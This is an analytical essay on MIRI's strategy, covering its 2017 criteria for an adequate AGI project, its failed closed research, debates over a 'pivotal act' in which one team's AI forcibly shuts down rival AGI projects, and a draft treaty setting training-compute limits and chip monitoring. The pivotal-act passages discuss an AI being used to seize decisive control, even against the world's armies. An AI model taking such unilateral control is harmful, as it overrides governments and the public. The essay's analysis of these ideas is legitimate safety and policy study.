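That document, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, was Yudkowsky's reply to an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. He wrote it in November 2017, and MIRI published it in 2022. It describes several levels of performance for each of six conditions, and the table gives the level he considered adequate.

| Condition | What an adequate project has |
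|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone up to the governing board understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical leaders may stand ready to erase the AI if it tries to publish it |
| Research closure | Everyone agrees to secrecy, and people see only what they need for their work |
| Operational security | A major government could not quietly steal the code without unusual effort; all staff pass strict screening, and the AI runs in a guarded room with no outside connection |
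| Commitment to the common good | The leaders promise to preserve human values and the rights of all sentient beings, and put avoiding harm to humanity before their other good ideas |
| Alignment mindset | The technical lead can invent deep new safety measures and has practically unlimited influence within the project |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

A project has to meet all six. If it had an even chance of meeting each one, and the chances were independent, it would succeed one time in sixty-four. They are not really independent, since a board that understands the danger is more likely to pay for guards. Still, the plan replaced the need for many groups to hold back with the need for one group to be excellent in many ways. Merging projects would not help much. Yudkowsky wrote that if one project keeps its secrets and the other doesn't, the combined project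 will not keep its secrets.

He thought that no existing project was close, and that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had "literally zero projects" to join. DeepMind's resources gave it the best chance, and he guessed that it might be able to save the world if it also closed off its research, improved its security, put trustworthy people in charge and somehow acquired the alignment mindset. OpenAI did better safety research but was further behind in several other ways.

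Yudkowsky called alignment mindset "the real killer" because leaders who don't have it can't easily tell who does, so they may hire someone who only sounds careful. He wrote that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Soares, though he wouldn't rule out one with Christiano in technical command. He admitted he had no clear instructions that would work without relying on particular people. This made the plan very hard for an outsider to assess, let alone for a company's board to follow.

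He also considered a single global project with far more computing power than anyone else and at least ten extra years to get alignment right. He called this "unrealistic" and told readers not to attempt it, because they would only create a more dangerous competitor. He also expected that if the project's AGI could be aligned, the people in command would use it terribly. Elsewhere he had argued that governments would fail to cooperate, but here he feared what they would do if they succeeded. That fear is a strong reason not to let governments build AGI, but it does not apply to an agreement under which nobody builds it.

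### The closed research programme

The research that MIRI began in 2017 was supposed to make the last step of the plan possible. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) says that MIRI's senior staff had concluded that AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought. They wanted to hire about ten more researchers over two years, mostly software engineers. MIRI expected to spend about $1.9 million in 2017. In 2020 it spent just over $7.4 million, some of it on moving staff during the pandemic.

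*2018 update* (Soares, 2018) described the research in general terms. Gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a model's numbers in training, works on an enormous range of tasks, but nobody designs the reasoning it produces, and people can't easily read it. MIRI wanted another basic method that worked as widely but that people could understand and align. It was also looking for parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and running software experiments on particular alignment problems. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

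Soares called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He thought people were confused about what it means to aim an AI at a goal, much as he had been confused about infinity when he was ten. The best mathematicians of 1700 had been confused about infinity too, but by twenty he no longer was, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts. He expected it to be a long time before the research produced anything that could sort pictures of cats.

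Almost nothing more is public, because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares said that writing papers took time away from research and that half-finished ideas wouldn't be much use to outsiders. He also said that results about how optimisation works might help someone build AGI sooner, and that MIRI couldn't tell in advance which ones would. For example, interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation, does nothing to make computers faster, but probability theory helped researchers discover machine learning even though it cannot recognise a cat by itself.

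The reason most particular to MIRI was that some of its researchers noticed they shied away from ideas they might later regret publishing. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to hire people, get scientific feedback and persuade donors, but he thought the research would go faster overall.

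In the same update he wrote that none of the people involved expected this research to end soon. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. It was moving too slowly, given how near they thought AGI was. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others began new experiments. MIRI was no more hopeful about other people's proposals than before.

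MIRI continued its other mathematical research and made some of it public. In 2020, for example, Scott Garrabrant published a framework for describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and the world. In a 2025 comment on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been absolutely the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

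Outsiders can learn little from this failure about how hard alignment is. It shows that a well-funded group with MIRI's approach did not get far in about four years. But only people inside MIRI saw the technical details, and even Soares could not say what had gone wrong. The secrecy may have kept dangerous ideas from spreading, but it also prevented outsiders from pointing out mistakes or taking over ideas that MIRI had dropped too early.

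### Whether planning a pivotal act does harm

Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, objected to any group attempting this plan, whereas MIRI's lack of progress was not a reason for others to avoid it. He knew people around effective altruism who argued that the best or only way to reduce AI risk was to help one team with a safe AGI forcibly shut down every other AGI project. He thought their arguments were flawed and that the idea harmed any institution that adopted it. He expected other laboratories to notice a project preparing to shut them down and to respond with fear and panic long before it could act.

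In *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a comment thread under Critch's post, a commenter named John replied that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the problems with acting together. John thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for the reactions Critch described. Christiano made the same kind of comparison and favoured governments. Neither explained how he reached his estimate, so they offer little help to a reader who is unsure about politics.

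Another commenter asked what the team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs. The commenter argued that every government would treat the team as an enemy and that countries would rebuild their chip factories. The team would then need an AI that could defeat all the world's armies, and would probably have to govern afterward. The commenter doubted that such an AI would be much easier to make safe than the full Friendly AI that the plan was meant to avoid. Someone replied that melting the GPUs once would not count as a pivotal act, because the team must also stop people from making more. They suggested using AI-driven propaganda or extremely hard-to-remove nanomachines, but conceded that these weren't realistic proposals.

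This objection is more damaging than the one about panic. If rebuilding the factories takes five years and the team has a two-year lead, researchers have seven years for a problem that may need twenty. To get the other thirteen, the team would have to keep chips under control, which is the kind of long political task that the pivotal act was supposed to make unnecessary. Copying researchers into software would avoid this, but only if a limited AI could do very advanced neuroscience, which commenters also doubted.

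In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions could instead change humanity's direction through many separate acts, which would take more coordination but involve less extreme risks. Yudkowsky disagreed in the comments. According to one reader's paraphrase, he denied that Critch's example, an "AI immune system", avoided steps that the public would now find unacceptable. If he was right, Critch's alternative was not politically easy. But a very unpopular measure that governments adopt openly still differs from one that a private team imposes on them.

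### Whether MIRI should have tried to slow AI down instead

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) criticised the older version of the plan, from around 2013, in which a small team would build a Friendly AI that changed the world by itself. Dai had been arguing against it since 2004. He claimed that MIRI could have known the plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy.

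His best argument is a dilemma for a small team working quickly and in secret, which cannot be sure it has found every hidden problem. If its members are cautious enough to realise this, they will never switch the AI on, and their plan is pointless. If they switch it on anyway, they are reckless. He pointed out that cryptographers have published security proofs, let the whole field check them, and learned years later that an assumption was wrong. He thought it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell so far short, because otherwise MIRI might well have destroyed the world.

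Dai also objected that the AI would have depended on MIRI's disputed views about the nature of morality, and that a few people would have held enormous power that most of the world would not have trusted them with. He thought the plan had predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race, and had made it hard for people who wanted a pause to get attention or money.

In 2004 he had suggested that MIRI put more effort into publicising the danger and studying how to increase human intelligence. He later proposed trying to delay all significant AI projects until enhanced people were old enough to work on the problem. Looking back, he thought slowing AI down had been the right strategy twelve years earlier and still was.

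Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, replied that MIRI's supporters had always considered the plan very bad and merely thought every other plan was worse, so listing its faults proved nothing without comparing it to the alternatives. He argued that an international project would probably have most of the same faults. He also doubted that MIRI's attempt to build Friendly AI had drawn many people into the race, since Yudkowsky's talks and introductions alone could have done that. He was also skeptical of human enhancement, because most living geniuses don't work on alignment and producing more of them might speed up dangerous AI as much as it helped alignment.

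Another commenter, who had spent years around MIRI's researchers, objected to the claim that MIRI had planned to take over the world itself. This person remembered a group that wanted to solve alignment, build up a research field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. Dai answered that he was mainly talking about an earlier period. After discussing the point with this commenter and one other person, he removed the phrase about taking over the world from his post.

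Dai's dilemma does not depend on hindsight, and it also applies to the 2017 plan, which involved closed research and a single team. His case for delay is less complete. A campaign in 2004 or 2013 would have faced a much smaller industry, but it would also have had no impressive AI systems to show, and he gives little reason to think that governments would have listened. He does show that MIRI's preferred plan had serious problems unrelated to whether its mathematics worked.

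### What was left without the plan

MIRI had always argued against relying on governments partly because it thought a technical project was more likely to work. In 2008, Yudkowsky preferred relying on one team because he thought unanimity was impossible, and in 2017 MIRI still considered a careful AGI project the most likely way for humanity to survive. By the end of 2020, Soares and Yudkowsky had given up on the research they had most hoped would help such a project, and they had no replacement for it.

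The failure of this plan strengthened the case for seeking a treaty, even though governments were no more competent than before. While a pivotal act seemed possible, someone could accept every argument against a treaty and conclude that people should work on alignment. Without that prospect, there was a lead of perhaps two years in which to solve a problem that might take decades, so even an unlikely way to get a long delay was worth pursuing. MIRI did not draw that conclusion until 2023.

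The new strategy kept parts of the old plan. One commenter on Dai's post described an international ban as the pivotal act MIRI is working on now. In the comments on MIRI's 2024 update, the "leading answer" to the danger was for humanity to prevent powerful AGI for long enough to develop enhanced or uploaded minds. The Arbital example also involved uploads, but a limited AGI had to be built first to produce them.

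## What changed MIRI's mind in 2023

In MIRI's January 2024 update, Bourgon gave two reasons for the new strategy. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful about persuading people because of the "moderate success" of its communications. Until recently, he wrote, the obstacles to an international agreement had looked so obvious that MIRI had much more hope of using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, even though alignment research had made little progress. He still called the situation bleak, though a little less so than a year earlier. In April, Stewart wrote that MIRI had become more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about agreements between governments.

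### Less hope of a technical solution

The discouraging news was how capable OpenAI's new models were. The company released ChatGPT, a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. MIRI already thought AGI might be close, but these models were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It now seemed more plausible to them that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms.

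Whether AGI needs new discoveries affects how much time alignment researchers have to work. Nobody can plan when a discovery will happen, so if AGI needs several more, it could be decades away. If existing methods are enough, developers mainly need more chips, data and money, which they can obtain.

In a staff poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers forecast when AGI would arrive, using the definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was nine years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, but one answer of 52 raised it considerably, and most researchers gave a figure under ten. MIRI concluded that AGI within a few years was a very real possibility and that it no longer seemed likely to be thirty or more years away.

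The poll is weaker evidence about what changed. MIRI gave no earlier results for comparison, so the poll doesn't show how much GPT-4 had changed the forecasts. The respondents were also colleagues who shared many assumptions, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among strangers would.

Nine years looked short because Yudkowsky thought alignment would take much longer. He had avoided giving a figure in 2021, but he gave a rough one in his TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). He wrote that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of that year, and that making superhuman intelligence safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. By "safe" he meant only that it would not kill literally everyone. If the work takes thirty years and AGI arrives in nine, researchers are twenty-one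 years short. With the mean forecast, they are still more than fifteen years short. Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, which would hardly have changed either shortfall.

GPT-4 was also some good news for anyone who wants a halt, because if progress comes mainly from larger training runs, governments can slow it by controlling chips. Yudkowsky had once said that he would be more hopeful about governments if AGI depended entirely on hardware. Bourgon did not make this argument in the update and cited GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only as a reason to expect less time.

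### More hope in the public

Before 2023, many people at MIRI thought it was a bad idea to talk much about how powerful AI could become, because other people would get excited and build it faster. A member of the communications staff described this attitude in a comment under MIRI's October 2023 leadership announcement. By then, many at MIRI believed that AI had already attracted so much attention that staying silent could no longer help. This made speaking out less risky, whether or not anyone was likely to listen.

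The same staff member also wrote that people in technology had brushed off MIRI's arguments for years, and that MIRI had wrongly assumed everyone else would too. Seven months of media appearances and polling had shown the public to be far more receptive. Ordinary people could now try GPT-4 for themselves, so AGI no longer sounded like distant science fiction.

The media appearances began in February 2023, when Yudkowsky gave an interview to Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency. On 29 March, TIME published an article in which he wrote that, according to his friends, people outside the industry who first heard that AGI might cause extinction responded, "maybe we should not build AGI, then." This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously. The article was the most viewed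 page on TIME's website for a week, and according to Stewart it led to some worried questions at a White House press briefing.

These are weak grounds for optimism about governments. Page views include readers who think the author is mad as well as readers he has convinced. Many critics picked out Yudkowsky's sentence saying that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The communications staff member, who had helped to edit the article, later said MIRI had not foreseen how people would take the sentence and called the wording a mistake. The friends' reports were second-hand, and they described first reactions from people who had never thought about AGI and gave up nothing by saying that nobody should build it. A government that wants AGI for its army or its economy would give up a great deal by agreeing not to build it.

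Expert opinion had shifted too, and MIRI thought the public statements of Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, were especially important. Hundreds of scientists and public figures also signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

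After that, the danger was harder to dismiss as a fringe worry. But the statement contained no call to stop, and the three companies kept building more capable systems. Yudkowsky and the chief executives agreed that AI might kill everyone but disagreed completely about what to do.

In December, Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a bipartisan Senate forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", slang for their estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Senators and their staff took notes. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of the year. Of the events he listed, the forum came closest to government action, though the senators had only asked for advice.

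MIRI concluded that public opinion would have to shift further before the world changed course. But it now seemed more likely that governments could pass meaningful regulations to hold back unaligned smarter-than-human AI, and that humanity could take on a "megaproject" to end the acute risk period.

If policymakers were not persuaded at once, Bourgon thought campaigners could still set precedents and prepare policies for governments to build on later, for instance after an AI disaster that people survived. If they couldn't get a halt, they could ask for an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to impose a halt when governments decide they need it. But fifteen months earlier, Soares had argued that warning shots probably wouldn't change much. The two views are compatible if a disaster does little by itself but more when officials already have a plan, which is roughly what one of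 Soares's critics had told him.

### Comparing two unlikely plans

None of this convinced MIRI that policy would probably work. Bourgon still thought it "very unlikely to save us" and preferred it only because the alternatives looked worse. MIRI was still comparing bad options when its communications strategy that May called persuading governments "the most viable path".

The comparison is easier to examine with some algebra. Let h be the chance that governments bring about a halt. Let s1 be the chance that humanity survives if they do, and s0 the chance that it survives if they don't. Then the overall chance of survival is

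h × s1 + (1 − h) × s0.

Extra policy effort raises h by some small amount, Δh, and so improves the chance of survival by

Δh × (s1 − s0).

Extra technical effort that raises s0 by Δs0 improves the chance of survival by (1 − h) × Δs0, which is roughly Δs0 while h is small.

The table compares the same amount of effort spent on one or the other. All the numbers are illustrations and none are MIRI's.

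| Situation | s1 | s0 | Δh from policy work | Δs0 from technical work | Survival gained by policy | Survival gained by technical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either change | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.000045 | 0.001 |
| Less technical hope only | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.000049 | 0.0002 |
| More policy hope only | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| After both changes | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.00098 | 0.0002 |

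Technical work does about twenty-two times as much good as policy work before either change, but after both, policy work does about five times as much good as technical work. With these numbers, MIRI should still do technical work if it only loses hope in it, because policy work is even worse, and technical work also stays slightly ahead if MIRI only gains hope in policy. Other numbers would give other results, but Bourgon named both changes, and the table shows why he might have needed both.

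Even in the last row, the policy work adds less than one chance in a thousand, so an organisation can make something its top priority while expecting it to fail.

Pessimism about alignment also affects the comparison, mainly by reducing Δs0. When s0 falls from 5% to 1%, a year of research achieves a fifth of what it did before, while the benefit of a halt, s1 − s0, grows only from 0.45 to 0.49.

The approximation leaves out that research also raises s1, because a halt is more useful if researchers know what to do with the time. This increases the probability of survival by h times the increase in s1. If h is 1% and a research project raises s1 by one percentage point, the probability of survival rises by 0.0001. If h is 30%, the same project adds 0.003, more than anything in the table. So the better the policy campaign goes, the more valuable alignment research becomes. Bourgon's plans were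 consistent with this. He was pessimistic that research would succeed unless policy gave it more time, but MIRI kept funding several kinds of research.

Bourgon has since given personal odds that are less extreme than MIRI's. In *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, Greenberg (2026) asked him whether building sufficiently intelligent systems was almost certain to end badly. Bourgon said he might put the chance at 75% or more on some days and at 25% on more optimistic ones. He considered either figure unacceptable and compared the risk to boarding a plane with a 25% chance of crashing.

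That is a good argument for a halt, but it doesn't show that policy should come before research. If s0 is 75%, a halt can add at most 25 percentage points, so the Δh of 0.002 from the table is worth at most 0.0005, which is still more than the 0.0002 from technical work in the last row. But if humanity has a 75% chance without a halt, alignment is probably easier than MIRI thinks, and a year of work on it would probably achieve more than the table assumes. The case for putting policy first therefore depends on the more pessimistic estimate of what research can do.

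### Whether public concern makes governments act

Nearly all of the 2023 evidence is about what people read, said or signed. For a halt to follow, the public has to become and stay worried, leaders have to act on that worry, and rival powers have to agree and keep their word. If each step has a 10% chance, given the ones before it, then h, the chance of a halt, is 0.1%. Raising the chance of lasting public concern to 50% raises h only to 0.5%, because the other two steps are as hard as before. Most of this evidence is about the first step, though the Senate forum was some evidence about the second.

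In the discussion of MIRI's leadership announcement, one commenter doubted that public concern would have much effect. The commenter argued that AI is valuable for national security, as nuclear weapons were, and that public opposition to nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s might have made little difference or might have pushed the work underground. The commenter was willing to defer to MIRI but remained "confused and apprehensive".

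Greenberg offered Bourgon a counterexample, arguing that governments had slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Bourgon agreed. He considers this a tragedy, because the risks did not justify losing so much benefit, but he accepts it as proof that governments can hold back a powerful technology. Nuclear power is a better example than human cloning or chemical weapons, since many companies and governments badly wanted it. But a country could give up reactors without fearing that a rival would use its own to dominate the world. Opposition also varied between countries, and France built many reactors. One such exception would matter little to a policy that only needs most countries to take part, but a single country on the scale of France could defeat a halt on AI.

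Bourgon brought up *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack on the United States. As he understands the history, Ronald Reagan was depressed for two weeks after watching it, and this did a lot to get him to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. If that is right, the film's effect on one man who could negotiate mattered more than the size of its audience. This is a reason to be cautious about counting page views, and perhaps to think that a few meetings could do more than a lot of publicity.

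By May 2026, Bourgon had spent more than two years on policy and communications, including meetings in Washington. He told Greenberg that policymakers had surprised and heartened him by engaging with the subject. When he explained that AI companies plan to automate AI research and then have the resulting systems solve the safety problems before the danger arrives, many replied, "Well, that sounds crazy." MIRI had noticed this receptiveness in 2023, and Bourgon still found it when he met policymakers in person. But he conceded that the political will for a halt did not seem to exist yet, and said he had no answer for how to create a consensus among world leaders.

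It is also uncertain how much MIRI contributed to the change in public opinion. The Δh in the table is the change produced by MIRI's own extra effort, which can be small even while h is rising quickly. MIRI considered its communications moderately successful, but in its update it also credited ChatGPT, Hinton, Bengio and the signatories of the extinction statement. If people became worried mainly because they had used a chatbot, they might have become nearly as worried without MIRI. The TIME article is the best evidence that MIRI could make a difference itself, since it reached a very large audience and led the White House press corps to ask about extinction.

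### How much the failed research explains

Soares and Yudkowsky had given up on MIRI's main research programme by the end of 2020, but MIRI did not put policy first until 2023. This delay suggests that the programme's failure was not a sufficient reason for the change. In 2021 and 2022, MIRI had less hope in its research and nothing better to replace it, which roughly matches the second row of the table. Soares later wrote that MIRI's morale had been low in those years.

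By late December 2022, MIRI had joined others in publicly saying that companies should stop building toward AGI. One employee recalled that it did this mostly on principle, because nobody there had a better idea than to state their real views and hope that it helped somehow. Their optimism about policy mostly came later, in 2023. This fits Bourgon's account quite well. MIRI was willing to speak out because it had no good alternative, and the response persuaded it to make this its main job.

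But at least some of the staff would not have changed their minds if they had still had hope for a technical solution. In the comments on MIRI's update, an employee wrote that without the premise that "we won't crack open alignment in time", they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". In the same discussion, a commenter replied to Wei Dai that if AI were easy to use for concrete tasks such as building nanotechnology, they would want someone to use it to prevent everyone else from destroying the world. They would not accept a lower chance of that plan working in exchange for a better chance that the United States and the European Union agreed to monitor large computing clusters. This is the old preference for a pivotal act, and the commenter had dropped it only because they thought people very probably couldn't control the first superintelligence.

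Much depends on that premise, and one commenter, who had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, thought MIRI was probably overconfident about how hard alignment was. The commenter wrote that MIRI had earlier been overconfident about how quickly it could solve alignment. They put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at about 50%, and saw about a 50% chance of losing most of the future's value in some other way even if alignment succeeded. That leaves about a 25% chance that things go well, odds that the commenter thought were more than enough to justify something like a pause. A person can therefore doubt MIRI's most disputed premise and still reach a similar conclusion.

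Another commenter worried that MIRI could lose public credibility if alignment research appeared to make progress in the next few years, either because the progress was real or because most people couldn't tell that it wasn't. If MIRI had staked everything on the claim that alignment is too hard, people would stop listening to its other warnings. MIRI's defenders answered that it should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. They also pointed out that policymakers can easily check that alignment is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it, but would find it much harder to check that a solution is generations away. This is a sensible reason for MIRI to rely in public on the claim that alignment is unsolved, but its own choice between policy and research still depends on whether a solution is generations away.

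The commenter who had compared alignment to the search for the ether was more hopeful and thought someone might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. Others complained that by giving up, MIRI had demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem. Someone replied that an organisation should do what it thinks will work and should not feign hope to keep other people trying. The reply is right about honesty, but if the announcement did drive researchers away, it lowered s0 a little, and that loss should be weighed against the gains from policy.

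### The dissent in the update

Thiergart, whose disagreement appears in a footnote to MIRI's update, shared some of these doubts about the decision but favored a different alternative. She had worked for several years in machine-learning laboratories and start-ups before joining MIRI. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people for experimental work, with the research increasingly supporting regulation.

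She thought there were too few technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI laboratories. She considered this gap more serious than the lack of philosophical arguments for the public, and thought MIRI might be unusually able to fill it. Regulators also needed to know what to measure, because a law restricting dangerous systems requires a test to identify them. She thought defining such tests should be a priority for at least the next one or two years, and that MIRI could use its older mathematical work to develop theoretical frameworks for them. She wanted organisations outside the AI companies to produce this knowledge, so that the companies would not be its only source.

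She mostly disagreed about the best way for MIRI to raise h. Bourgon compared policy and research in general, but what an organisation should do also depends on what its staff are good at. If a team of researchers can raise h by 0.002 through technical advice and only by 0.0005 through public campaigning, they should give the advice, even if campaigning would be better for an organisation with different people.

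MIRI's October announcement partly supports Thiergart on this point. Someone replying there on MIRI's behalf doubted that it should focus heavily on talking directly with policymakers, because this was "pretty far outside of our area of expertise". MIRI's charitable status also limited how much it could spend on influencing policy. The person replying saw these as reasons to concentrate on the general public, whereas Thiergart saw MIRI's strengths as a reason to concentrate on experts. The TIME article suggests that MIRI could reach the public better than one would expect from its background in mathematics, and it had no comparable success with regulators.

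MIRI later did some of what she wanted. By April 2024, she and Peter Barnett were the first two members of its new technical governance research team. Stewart listed alternative safety standards and advice to policymakers among the team's tasks.

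## What the proposed halt requires

Yudkowsky set out the terms of a halt in a few sentences of his TIME article in March 2023. By November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team had written a draft treaty with the same aim. The draft lets people keep running the AI they already have, puts conditions on the use of force, and adds restrictions on research.

### From an article to a draft treaty

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the cap over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. If he could write the laws, he might exempt AIs trained only for biology, provided they were not trained on internet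 text and their training stopped before they began to talk or plan. But he would drop this exemption immediately if it complicated matters.

Yudkowsky also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of one. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said he wanted the world to threaten nuclear attacks on countries that refused to stop. Yudkowsky replied that he had suggested no such thing, and meant that states should destroy a data centre that might kill everyone even if its nuclear-armed owner threatened nuclear retaliation. The correction is fair, since the owner makes the nuclear threat in his scenario, but anyone who carried out the policy would still be relying on the owner not to follow through.

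The off switch, MIRI's fallback from 2024, is easier to support than a halt, because even an official who thinks superintelligence is far away could agree to prepare for a halt without ordering one. By May 2025, the Technical Governance Team was treating the off switch and the halt as parts of one policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, compares this policy, called "Off Switch and Halt", with a national project to take control of AI worldwide, light regulation like today's, and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. Barnett and Scher thought the other three carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

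In the November report, Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to use an off switch, because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments must control how people use it as well as how they train its successors. They also think that large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet but may appear once more states understand what is at stake. They would rather stop now, while stopping is easier.

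### Who would be in charge

The draft has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead the coalition because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, which is about the same lead Yudkowsky allowed for in 2021.

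The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body under the council would track chips, inspect facilities and propose changes to the limits. The technical body's director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Both council members would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

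This arrangement gives other countries very little power. They can recommend amendments, but the council adopts them without a wider vote, and a country that leaves the treaty must give up its large chip clusters. The paper defends the small council because it can respond quickly and reflects who actually has power over AI. The paper is probably right that neither superpower would let a large assembly decide how much AI it may build. But a country such as India or France would have to accept duties that two other governments could rewrite.

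The need for consensus also weakens the treaty's checks on China and the United States, where they matter most. A country that suspects cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, which requires the host to open a site within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites. A formal finding that either country had broken the treaty seems to need consensus too. The draft partly makes up for this by having each of them run its own intelligence effort and giving both everything the technical body learns. The council could police a small country, but its two members would have to watch each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their arms control treaties.

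Taiwan also complicates a halt, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. The authors suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan does not belong to the treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States.

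### How much training would be legal

The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic that chips perform.

Anyone could do a training run of up to 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit the code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs above 10^24 would be illegal. Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, has a separate limit of 10^23, which applies to every model that existed before the treaty. The draft also requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, common Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

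MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives the same four figures. The conference version of the report, which Scher and colleagues published in July 2026, repeats the limits of 10^22, 10^24 and sixteen chips but leaves out the full treaty text, including the limit on post-training. The authors describe all these numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

The limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the treaty's maximum. By 2025, developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4. Under the treaty, nobody could train a new model even at GPT-4's scale. The authors would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can predict those with confidence before training. They set the compute limit low in case algorithms improve, and because setting it too high could be fatal.

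A calculation shows how the limit on chips supports the limits on training. The amount of computation in a run is

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and 40% is a reasonable figure for utilisation. In a year, sixteen chips do

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

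This is twenty times the monitoring threshold and twice the post-training limit, but only a fifth of the maximum for a new model. The paper's assumptions are more favourable to the developer: 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast as 16-bit. The table shows how long sixteen chips would take under each set of assumptions. The paper gives the times for 10^22 and 10^24, and the others follow from the same calculation.

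| Amount of training | 16 chips, 40% of 10^15 FLOP a second | 16 chips, authors' assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, limit on post-training | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP, limit on new models | 5 years | 2 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a frontier run | 2,500 years | 1,000 years |

The authors' column is the better test of the treaty, because a cheater would run the chips as efficiently as possible. In a week, sixteen unmonitored chips could complete a run that requires permission. They would need two years to train an illegal new model, and they could not train a frontier model. The limit on post-training is much easier to break, because the same chips could exceed it in under three months.

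Under the paper's assumptions, a developer using a large data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours and finish a frontier run in about two months. The coalition therefore has to monitor continuously how the chips in large data centres are being used, rather than just count them once a year.

### Finding the chips

Each member would have 120 days to find its covered clusters and bring them into facilities that inspectors could visit. It would send the technical body a register of the chips, update it every ninety days, and normally give two weeks' notice before moving any. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

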